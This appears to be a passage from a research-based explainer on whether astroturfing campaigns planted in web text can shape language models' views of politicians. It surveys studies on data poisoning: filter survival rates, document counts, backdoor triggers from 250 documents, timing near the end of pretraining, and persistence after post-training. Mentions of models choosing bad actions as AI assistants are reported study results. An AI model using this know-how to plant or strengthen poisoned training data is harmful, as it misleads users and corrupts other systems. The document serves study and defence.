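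The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on their sites as ordinary text. A crawler would save these like any other article, and a government paying for favourable coverage is more likely to buy a sponsored article than a banner ad. Llama reproduced the commercially distributed Chinese press release, which also suggests that paid text can end up in training data.

### When a machine rewrites the corpus

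Some developers train on web pages that a language model has rewritten in cleaner prose. The rewriting removes some kinds of planted text, but not all.

Graf and colleagues took 300 documents that had passed all the filters and planted claims in them that one company or product was better than a rival. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each document a paragraph at a time, with instructions to write in Wikipedia-style English. GPT-4.1 judged that the claim was still present in 65.3% of the rewritten documents. Planted strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, and a meaningless trigger word, meant to set off harmful answers later, survived in 6.7%.

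A paraphrase changes the wording but should keep the meaning, so a competent one should include a claim like "this company's cars are more comfortable" but has no reason to keep the trigger word, which has no meaning. If a developer replaced the whole corpus with paraphrases, the inclusion estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The test used one rewriting model and one prompt, and the judge checked whether a claim was present, not how strongly the text stated it.

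Claims that survive rewriting may be harder to trace than the original comments. Software that looks for near-duplicates of the comments could miss them, and so could a memorisation test based on the original wording. The instruction to imitate Wikipedia might also turn a gushing comment into a flat statement of fact, although the researchers didn't measure this.

### Other corpora

Dolma 3's filters are one set among many, and the major AI companies don't publish theirs. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through their reconstructions of three other public sets. The filters behind C4, an older Google corpus, kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and those of DCLM, a corpus from an academic and industry collaboration, kept 0.2%. The DCLM figure is very rough because it amounts to about four pages. Given this spread, a comment's chance of survival, 4% in Dolma 3,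 could be several times higher or many times lower in another training set.

Even with identical filters, the choice of text-extraction program changes which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, put the same crawled pages through three programs and then through DCLM's filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived in any version survived in more than one. On about a quarter of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single program accounted for 60% or more of those pages. A campaign concentrated on a few sites could therefore be well represented in one company's corpus and absent from another's.

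Li and colleagues got up to 71% more text by combining the pages from several programs, without lowering the models' test scores, and they recommend that developers do the same. Developers who follow this advice would probably also take in more planted comments, because they would keep more pages.

One small check of such simulations against real text comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched FineWeb for pages from a website they knew served machine-generated nonsense to crawlers. Common Crawl had saved 36 of these pages in the two crawls they searched. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of such pages, so they expected to find about one, and they found exactly one among more than 443 million documents. A single page can't confirm a rate, and whole pages of nonsense differ from comments under news stories. But the match suggests that running public filters on saved pages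 can roughly predict what ends up in a released corpus.

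## Does repetition make a model believe a claim?

Repetition can make a model more likely to assert a claim, even a false one, but the number of documents needed varies. A few hundred can install a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, while teaching a model a false fact has typically taken thousands. The effect also depends on how varied the documents are and what else the model was trained on.

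### Copies, paraphrases and separate sources

A campaign can repeat itself by pasting the same text many times, by rewording one claim, or by making apparently unconnected sources agree.

A model learns less from each additional copy of the same sentence. In training, each example raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "honest" a probability of 10% after "Mayor Tarrant is", 1 − p is 0.9. Once the model has memorized the sentence and gives "honest" a probability of 99%, 1 − p is 0.01. Further copies then change almost nothing, even though the model may have learned little more than the sentence itself.

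A paraphrase puts the claim after a different opening, where the model still predicts it poorly, so the training update is large again. Because all the texts link Tarrant to honesty in different words, strengthening that link lowers the loss on all of them at once.

The training loss has no term for the number of authors, so 500 residents and one contractor with 500 accounts give the model the same training signal if they write the same words. Independent writers tend to mention different details and write different kinds of text, but a campaign can imitate this by ordering letters, interviews and local news items instead of 500 comments.

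Early research on duplicated data, around 2021 and 2022, mostly studied memorisation. Models recited passages far more often when the training data contained many copies, which gave developers another reason to remove duplicates. Other researchers studied rare facts and linked a model's accuracy on a fact to the number of documents about it, as Krestnikov (2026) notes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

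Graf and colleagues tested the effect of repeating a small set of texts many times. They trained models from scratch on web text containing planted comparisons between companies, such as the claim that Citroen's cars are more comfortable than Renault's. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the same company as the planted text than to that answer with the names swapped. Base models trained without planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

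Because the dose was a share of all training tokens and each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the same share meant twenty times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. Converting the shares into amounts makes the pattern clearer:

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards planted company (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
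| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The shift follows the amount of planted text more closely than its share, and the three model sizes in between broadly fit the same pattern. The shift levels off at around 20 points. Each planted text had roughly 50 tokens, so at 5.2 million tokens the largest model had processed each of the 40 texts about 2,600 times. Increasing that to 26,000 times added almost nothing. Using more distinct texts might have raised this limit, but Graf and colleagues didn't test this. The figures in the table are for texts formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, but plain text worked nearly as well at the highest dose. All these results are for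 base models, and post-training removed most of the shift in the larger models.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's assistant model, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated a false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). In one series of tests, the researchers kept the number of AI-written documents at 40,000 but changed how much those documents differed from one another, from paraphrases of a single description to a wide range of document types.

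Paraphrases did about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but much worse when the model had to use the fact. One such task was estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. By analogy, many rewordings of one sentence might change a model's answer to "Is Mayor Tarrant honest?" but not its advice on whether to do business with Brackwater's town hall.

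### How many documents does it take?

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the false fact typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so that range is about one to five million tokens on a single claim.

Plausible claims, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the breakaway LIV tour in 2022, needed fewer documents than absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. With 10,000 documents, models mostly accepted the plausible claims when asked directly, whereas acceptance of absurd claims kept rising with more documents. Variety also mattered more for absurd claims. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated only 2,000 different documents, plausible claims took hold just as well, but the share of answers that agreed with one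 absurd claim fell from 80% to 50%.

The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question partly predicted how strongly the model would come to believe the claim. Praise for an obscure mayor should therefore be relatively easy to teach, because nothing the model has learned contradicts it. It should be harder to make a model believe that a famous politician with a widely reported conviction never stood trial.

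*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) also reports a belief rate that rises with the number of documents per fact, but the rate is for facts the model never trained on. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on documents about 40 false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt. They then put one of 80 new false facts in the tag and counted a success if the model acted on it without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

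The success rate was 0.08 before training, 0.21 with either one or ten documents per training fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for one document per fact, but its table shows that this is the rate for the untrained model.) Training made the model more likely to treat whatever was in the tag as its own knowledge. The figures don't measure how belief in a claim grows with the number of documents about it.

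The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents on each. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact and simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The scoring was strict, and if answers that mention the tag also count, the rate in the 40-fact experiment starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.57.

The two papers' results therefore shouldn't be plotted on one curve. Slocum and colleagues trained a model almost nine times as large on the same claim they later asked about, and left the claim out of the prompt. Their range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is more relevant to campaigns, but it isn't a threshold for them either. Half of the training documents supported the claim and none of the new ones disputed it, whereas a campaign's texts are scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data and may have to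 compete with critical texts.

### Why 250 documents can install a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller numbers of documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger string and ended in random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

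With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce garbled text, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With only 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates visibly damaged text, and the trigger caused increases of over 200. In another experiment, the trigger switched the model from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data.

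If the trigger appears only in the planted documents, gibberish follows it in all 250 cases, whether the corpus has six billion tokens or 260 billion, because the extra clean text doesn't contain the trigger. A politician's name, however, also appears in other text, and more often in a larger corpus, so 250 favourable texts would matter far more for Tarrant than for a well-known politician.

The planted documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. Together, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, equivalent to 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, slightly more planted text moved the preference between two companies by 11 points. Similar amounts of text can therefore install a reliable trigger in one case and only tilt an opinion in another, though the two studies differ in other ways too. Souly and colleagues did not test opinions or any claim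 that other documents dispute.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had earlier tested both kinds of change in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, a preference for one product over another was still measurable after post-training. The gibberish trigger persisted when planted text made up only 0.001%.

### One consistent story

A coordinated campaign can repeat one story about a politician, whereas critics tend to have different complaints. Krestnikov tested whether this consistency makes a model more likely to favor false claims over true ones. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one condition and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

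Researchers usually test such models by checking whether the correct answer is more probable than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten possible errors. The correct answer beats every error by ten to one, although the model gives truth and falsehood equal weight. He therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

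share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

In this example the share is 50%, as it should be for a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors. Smaller models showed no advantage. The usual test would have given a much higher figure, because the correct answer beat the error in the training data in 87.4% of pairs. The correct answer had no advantage against a single consistent false rule. Its share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. The contrast also appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer had a share of about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against one rule.

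The models favoured the false rule once it was more common than the correct one. When 60% of the solutions were false, they preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, in 90%. Preferences between answers can therefore be more lopsided than the training data.

The 59% figure comes from mathematics problems, where correct solutions follow from rules that a model can learn and apply to new problems. No comparable rules determine whether "honest" is the right word for a mayor such as Tarrant, so the figure gives little reason to expect that models would favour true opinions over scattered false ones. The models in the study also started with no knowledge, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

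The result for the consistent rule is more relevant because commercial models are trained with the same objective, which does not depend on whether a text is true. Krestnikov got a similar result with real prose. He replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and trained models on an even mix of original and altered text. The models ranked the original paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

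But a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and left the remaining steps correct, did worse than the others. The correct answer's share was then 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Campaigns often falsify a few claims about a person while most other text about the world stays accurate, so they may resemble this rule more than one that corrupts every problem of a type. The analogy is too loose to show that models resist such campaigns.

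A consistent campaign has another advantage, which follows from the arithmetic behind Krestnikov's measure. The word it repeats can be the model's most probable choice even when the words that contradict it are more probable in total. Suppose a model gives "honest" a probability of 40% after "Mayor Tarrant is", and divides the other 60% equally among twelve criticisms, such as "lazy" and "corrupt". Each criticism gets 5%, so a chatbot that always picks the most probable word would call her honest.

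### When the model already knows better

On average, models that already answer correctly are slow to switch to a false answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. The texts imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of writing. Some stated the correct fact, and others made a plausible false claim, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

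When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. Between a quarter and a third of answers typically matched neither version, so in the even mix the correct answer still had a modest lead, presumably because of the models' earlier training. (The paper's abstract implies that an even mix was enough to exceed 55%, but its detailed results don't support this.)

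The averages hide how suddenly a model's preference on a fact could change. It often stayed the same for a long time during training and then flipped quickly. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts also changed more than specialised ones, which is surprising if plentiful earlier text protects a fact. Doubling the false texts about a well-known person might therefore leave the model's preference on one claim unchanged and reverse it on another.

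### Conflicting biographies

Experiments with invented people come closer to the problem of reputation, although the conflicting claims are about biographical facts, not character. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. They trained Llama 2 7B on five texts for each version, with each version in a different style, such as newspaper articles for one and social media posts for the other.

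The newspaper version was more probable than the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons and more probable than the novel version in 63.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. Correctly spelled text was more probable than misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. The advantage of newspapers over social media was large for birth dates (77.6%) and almost absent for employers (52.5%). In one series of models, it grew with model size. If the effect holds for opinions, scripted newspaper articles like the ones Waight and colleagues studied would influence a model more than the same number of casual comments.

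Li and colleagues think that models pick up such preferences because texts in some styles usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, other texts supported the first group's version over the second's by up to nine to one. For the rest, the only evidence was one text from each group, and the model tended to favour the first group's version. Nine-to-one support for novels also reversed the model's usual preference for newspapers over novels.

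When a source agrees with others on one claim, a model can therefore give more weight to that source's other claims too. A propaganda site that mostly copies accurate news might benefit from this, although the experiment used only invented newspapers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) sets majority and repetition against source credibility within a single prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Slocum and colleagues found no such benefit from famous names. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and the model accepted the false facts at about the same rate in each case. Their result may differ because their documents all supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources.

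When training texts conflict, a model may retain the version it doesn't give as its answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) compared models trained on conflicting biographies with models trained on only one version. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the study read off a provisional prediction at each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the certainty of these predictions rose at the same pace with and without conflicting data until about layer 40. With conflicting data, it then fell as probability moved to the competing answer. Altering the model's internal activity sometimes switched its answer, but this worked much less well for real people and events than for invented ones. Results on fictional biographies may therefore not fully carry over to real politicians.

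A model can give different versions of a fact depending on how it is asked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts and then retrained them on texts with a different answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check each answer, they could confirm both the old and new ones as correct. They also learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it themselves. An early effect of a campaign might therefore show up when someone asks "Is Tarrant honest?" but not when they ask "What is Tarrant like?"

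### A thousand texts for and a hundred against

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 varied texts that praise Tarrant, 100 that criticise her, and nothing else about her. If the model simply matches frequencies, it will favour praise with a probability of 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. Such predictions can be accurate. When Krestnikov trained a model on an even mix of correct solutions and solutions that followed one consistent false rule, it split its probability almost exactly in half. But each of his models trained on many thousands of similar problems, so it had plenty of text to learn the rules from.

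A model that learned the corpus perfectly would predict 91%, but a thousand short texts may leave it far from that. A thousand comments of 50 tokens each come to 50,000 tokens, and in Graf and colleagues' small models, between 26,000 and 60,000 planted tokens moved preferences by only three to five points. A thousand articles of 500 tokens each come to half a million tokens, an amount that moved preferences by roughly 11 to 16 points. The effect on Tarrant could be larger, because Citroen and Renault already had reputations in the training data and she has almost none. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

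The prediction also assumes that the texts are varied and that all of them reach the model. If the praise consisted of lightly reworded copies of 50 texts, and the developer removed the near-duplicates, 50 favourable texts would remain alongside 100 critical ones, and frequency matching would predict 33% praise.

Even with enough text, a single ratio ignores context, such as the style of the preceding words. Suppose the texts divide as follows:

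| | Praise | Criticism | Predicted praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 950 | 20 | 98% |
| News articles | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| All texts | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

Frequency matching within each style predicts 98% praise after an opening that reads like a comment and 38% after one that reads like a news report. A chatbot's answer to "Tell me about Mayor Tarrant" usually reads more like a news report or an encyclopedia entry than a comment, so 38% may be the better estimate, even though the campaign outnumbers the critics ten to one.

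If the model always chose the more probable verdict, it would always praise Tarrant when writing in the style of a comment and always criticise her when writing in the style of a news report. It would then have no stable belief about her, and a researcher who tested only one style would miss this.

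## Does training on campaign text change a model's judgments, and does the change last?

Training on campaign text can change a model's judgments, and part of the change can survive post-training, though how much survives varies widely. In the largest models of one experiment, post-training removed roughly four-fifths or more of a planted preference. The best evidence about political leaders comes from a model trained on the campaign text at the very end of its training, when new text probably has the most influence. Experiments that mixed planted text into pretraining from the start tested companies, facts and AI systems rather than political leaders.

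### Extra training on scripted news

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain a commercial model without state media in its data, so for their third study they further trained Llama 2 13B, an open base model from Meta. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

The researchers trained three copies of a model on different Chinese texts. The first got scripted news, which newspapers had printed on the central government's orders. The second got unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third got general web text from CulturaX, matched only by length, after the researchers had removed anything that resembled state-coordinated media.

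The researchers saved a snapshot of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them contain at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the two trillion in Llama 2's original training. Each snapshot then went through the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English.

The test used 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer from the model with extra training to one from a Llama 2 that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o should pick the first model's answer about 50% of the time. After 6,400 scripted examples, it picked that model's answer almost 80% of the time. That was the first snapshot, so fewer examples might have been enough.

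Some answers changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted examples, the answer was that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". Training on unscripted news instead produced the answer that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system. After training on web text, the answer was still that China is autocratic.

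The 80% is the share of answers that became more favourable. It doesn't measure how much they changed, so a model whose answers all became slightly more favourable would score 100%. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again increased the share of favourable answers the most.

Only 45 of the 144 questions were about people: nine on each of five leaders (Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping), such as whether the leader had done more good than harm. The other 99 were about the political system or institutions such as courts, elections and the central bank. The 80% figure covers all 144 questions, so it corresponds to about 115 of them. In the extreme case, these could be all 99 on institutions and the system plus only 16 of the 45 on leaders, which would mean no improvement in the model's view of the leaders. A split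 that lopsided is unlikely, but the pooled figure is weaker evidence about people than about institutions.

### What the comparison texts rule out

All three collections made the answers more favourable, including the general web text, so some of the shift comes from extra training on Chinese. But scripted news had a larger effect than web text, so Chinese text in general can't explain the whole result. Scripted news also had a larger effect than unscripted news, which makes it unlikely that the model was only picking up the usual tone of Chinese newspapers on similar subjects.

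However, the topic categories used for matching were broad, such as "local politics" and "business and finance", so a scripted article about a leader's speech could be paired with an unscripted one about a road-building budget. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gap between the two kinds of news may therefore reflect differences in subject. But the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap leaves out whatever influence the state had on both kinds.

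The models' answers about five other countries, including the United States and Russia, changed much less, so the extra training had not simply made their answers more favorable to every government.

When the researchers asked the China questions in other languages, scripted news had the strongest effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, with some effect in English. Traditional Chinese and Japanese also share more tokens than Korean does with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English comments about the invented Mayor Tarrant might similarly affect what a model writes about her in French, which shares many tokens with English, but nobody has tested this.

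The main result and the spillover both held when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect on Chinese answers. The slant may therefore have survived partly because the original post-training was mostly in English. Commercial post-training is much longer and covers many languages, so it could remove more of the slant.

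*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a similar experiment that further trained two Qwen3 models on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The models then debated politics with simulated users, and the experiment measured how often they ended up adopting the user's position. Before the extra training, both models did so more often with users on the left. Training on Grokipedia reversed this tendency in the 8-billion-parameter model and largely erased it in the 32-billion-parameter one. The experiment shows that changing the source of a model's political text can change whom the model agrees with, although neither encyclopedia is an astroturfing campaign and the test concerned political positions, not people.

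### How extra training differs from pretraining

Extra training on campaign text probably has a larger effect than the same text would have in pretraining, for two reasons. A model partly overwrites what it learned earlier as it trains on new text, and Waight and colleagues point out that their model trained on the state media last. Every example in the experiment was also scripted news, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media.

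The researchers also used a cheaper training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of the model's weights, 5,120 by 5,120 in many of Llama 2 13B's layers. B and A are long, narrow tables, here with a width of 32, so together they have 327,680 adjustable numbers, compared with 26.2 million in W. Reducing the width to 8 hardly affected the results. Full training can make changes that this method can't, and it isn't obvious whether those changes would strengthen or weaken the slant.

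The effect of a given amount of text also varies during pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured models of four sizes at many points during training from scratch and found that their sensitivity to planted text changed with both size and training progress. The planted texts taught the models to produce gibberish or switch languages, not to hold opinions. Waight and colleagues present their experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they audited commercial models to look for evidence of the effect in practice.

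### Rival companies in pretraining

Graf and colleagues avoided the problem of order by mixing planted text into pretraining from the start. The planted text compared companies, favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. None of it praised or criticised a person.

After pretraining, the models went through post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples, none of which contained planted text. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the results with chat-formatted text were:

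| Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Appearances of each text | Shift before post-training (points) | Shift after post-training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 260 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 2,600 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 26,000 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens, the 40 texts of roughly 50 tokens each appeared this often:

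520,000 / (40 × 50) = 260

The lowest dose is a tiny share of the corpus but amounts to 10,400 appearances of planted text. If about 4% of comments on crawled pages reach the corpus, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation, a campaign would need to post about 260,000 comments to get that many in. The Chinese government could do this easily, but the mayor's 2,000 comments would fall far short.

Post-training removed between 80% and 86% of the shift in the largest model. It removed less in the smallest model, whose shift at the highest dose fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, leaving about 40%. The larger models' shifts were at least as big before post-training, so this difference did not arise because they had learned less from the planted text.

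The shift that remains in the larger models is hard to distinguish from noise. With 60 test questions across the three pairs, a shift of 2.6 points amounts to a different answer on one or two questions. The remaining shift also doesn't consistently increase with the dose. In the model with 709 million parameters, it was 2.7 points at the middle dose but only 0.9 at the highest, which had ten times as much planted text.

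The format probably matters for a comment campaign, because most comments don't look like chatbot transcripts. Graf and colleagues also tested texts without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" or "Q" and "A". At the highest dose, unlabelled text moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as chat-formatted text. After post-training, that model differed from the unplanted model by −0.3 points. In the smallest model, 9.0 points remained after post-training, slightly more than with chat-formatted text.

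This is the most reassuring result for people worried about comment campaigns, but it has limits. Even the unlabelled texts were a question followed by an answer, so they resembled a chatbot conversation more than most comments do. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The share that survived fell as models grew, but that trend is a poor guide to models hundreds of times larger.

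### Other tests of persistence

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had reached a more worrying conclusion with larger models. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. The planted conversations favoured one product over another in 50 pairs and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons. Like Graf and colleagues, they then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example conversations, but they followed it with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

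After both stages, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions they hadn't trained on. This bias appeared in generated text as well as in probabilities. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and supported this with invented areas for both states. Unlike the study's other attacks, this one didn't require the user to include a special trigger.

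The dose doesn't explain why this effect persisted. If one model received all 100 comparisons, as the description suggests, each comparison got about a million planted tokens, which is between the lowest and middle doses in Graf and colleagues' largest model. The post-training data differed, and Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model on about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 in the later study. The two studies also address different questions. Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if they could still measure it, so a preference could lose four-fifths of its strength and still count.

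A few of the factual comparisons involved people, such as whether Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. These test knowledge of dates, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model's opinion of either man has changed.

A newer experiment suggests that the direction of post-training matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI behavior making up about 1% of the tokens. Some models got documents in which AIs behaved well, and others got documents in which they behaved badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

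Before post-training, the model without extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Negative documents raised this to 51%, and positive ones lowered it to 9%. All the models then had the same post-training, which included more than two million conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with positive documents still chose the bad action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. The model with negative documents chose it less often than the model without extra documents, so the harm had not lasted.

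Post-training here trains models to behave well, which reinforces the positive documents and works against the negative ones, so the result doesn't show that praise generally lasts and smears don't. When the subject is a politician, developers usually train models to be balanced, which works against both praise and smears. In other versions of the experiment, Tice and colleagues found ways of adding negative documents that had a lasting effect, so even the difference between good and bad behaviour doesn't always hold.

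Adding the positive documents only during the final 10% of base training achieved most of the benefit. This supports the suspicion that state media had an especially strong effect on Waight and colleagues' model because it came last in training. A campaign might therefore have more effect if its text ends up in the smaller, carefully chosen datasets that developers often save for the end of pretraining.

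None of these experiments that trained models from scratch planted an opinion about a named person. The only evidence about people comes from the experiment on Chinese leaders, which added its text late in training and did not mix it with other text. The results for companies may carry over to someone like Tarrant, because training treats both as names with words around them, but post-training may make a model more cautious about politicians than about aircraft.

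### Erased or only suppressed

When a preference fades after post-training, the model may have lost it or may have learned not to show it when answering as an assistant. In the second case, the preference could reappear under an unusual prompt or after more training.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that post-training suppresses partisanship without removing it. Tam compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them political. The base model completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", while the assistant version produced a neutral list of key events. The base model's completions didn't consistently favour one side, since they also described Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan favoured by the American left, as a disaster.

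To look inside the assistant, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. At the 18th of the model's 32 layers, the activity for a given text is a list of 4,096 numbers, h, and the partisan score is:

s = h · w

Here w is the direction, another list of 4,096 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Given one random tweet from each party, the score put them in the right order 93.5% of the time. The scores of the 84 sentences spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the assistant. Even so, earlier research had found that artificially increasing the activity along this direction still made the assistant's answers more partisan, though sometimes in favour of the wrong party.

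This is good evidence that the assistant can still produce partisan text, but weaker evidence that it has kept an opinion. A model needs to recognise Republican and Democratic language to describe both sides fairly, so a direction that separates them should remain after perfect neutrality training. Tam found the direction in the assistant version, and warns that the base model's scores on it can't be read as partisan leanings. The study also didn't plant any text, so it can't show what happens to a judgment that came from a campaign.

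After post-training in Graf and colleagues' experiment, the models' probabilities moved back towards their starting point, so bland wording can't explain why the preference seemed to disappear. But the researchers tested the post-trained models only in the chat format. A larger model may be better at keeping contexts apart, and could still prefer Citroen when it continues a car forum thread, even if it shows no preference as an assistant. That would explain why the effect faded more in larger models, though this is speculation.

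Researchers could test whether post-training erased the preference by giving the post-trained model plain text to continue instead of a chat question. They could also train it on a handful of new pro-Citroen texts, and do the same with a model that had never seen planted text. If the first model picked up the preference faster, post-training hadn't fully erased it. Tice and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to resist further training and return to what they learned in pretraining, which gives some reason to expect this result.

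Anyone who starts from the base model gets the preference at full strength, whichever explanation is right. Developers often release both the base and post-trained versions of open models, and other companies build assistants on the base version. A planted preference that one company's post-training removes could therefore survive in another company's product.

### The next model and the same archives

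Post-training changes one model's weights but not the training data. When a developer pretrains a new model, any campaign text still in the corpus affects that model too, and post-training has to counteract it again.

Campaign text is likely to remain in training data after the campaign ends. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, and developers routinely combine crawls from many years. If Tarrant's office stopped paying its firm and the news site deleted every comment, the copies in old crawls would remain. Waight and colleagues found that newer commercial models can still complete Chinese state phrases, which is consistent with old text persisting, although it doesn't show where the developers got the text. Neither removing duplicates nor rewriting with a language model reliably removes such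 text, because removing duplicates usually leaves one copy and rewriting preserves most planted claims.

New independent text about a person can weaken a campaign's effect on later models. In the earlier counting example, 60 planted comments raised the share of "honest" after "Mayor Tarrant is" from 10% to 64%. If Tarrant became a national figure and a later corpus included another 900 independent sentences with that opening, 10% of them continuing with "honest", the share would fall to 154 in 1,000, or about 15%, even with all the planted comments still included. If nobody wrote about her again, the share would remain 64% in every new corpus that kept the comments.

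## Do commercial models judge political leaders as state media do?

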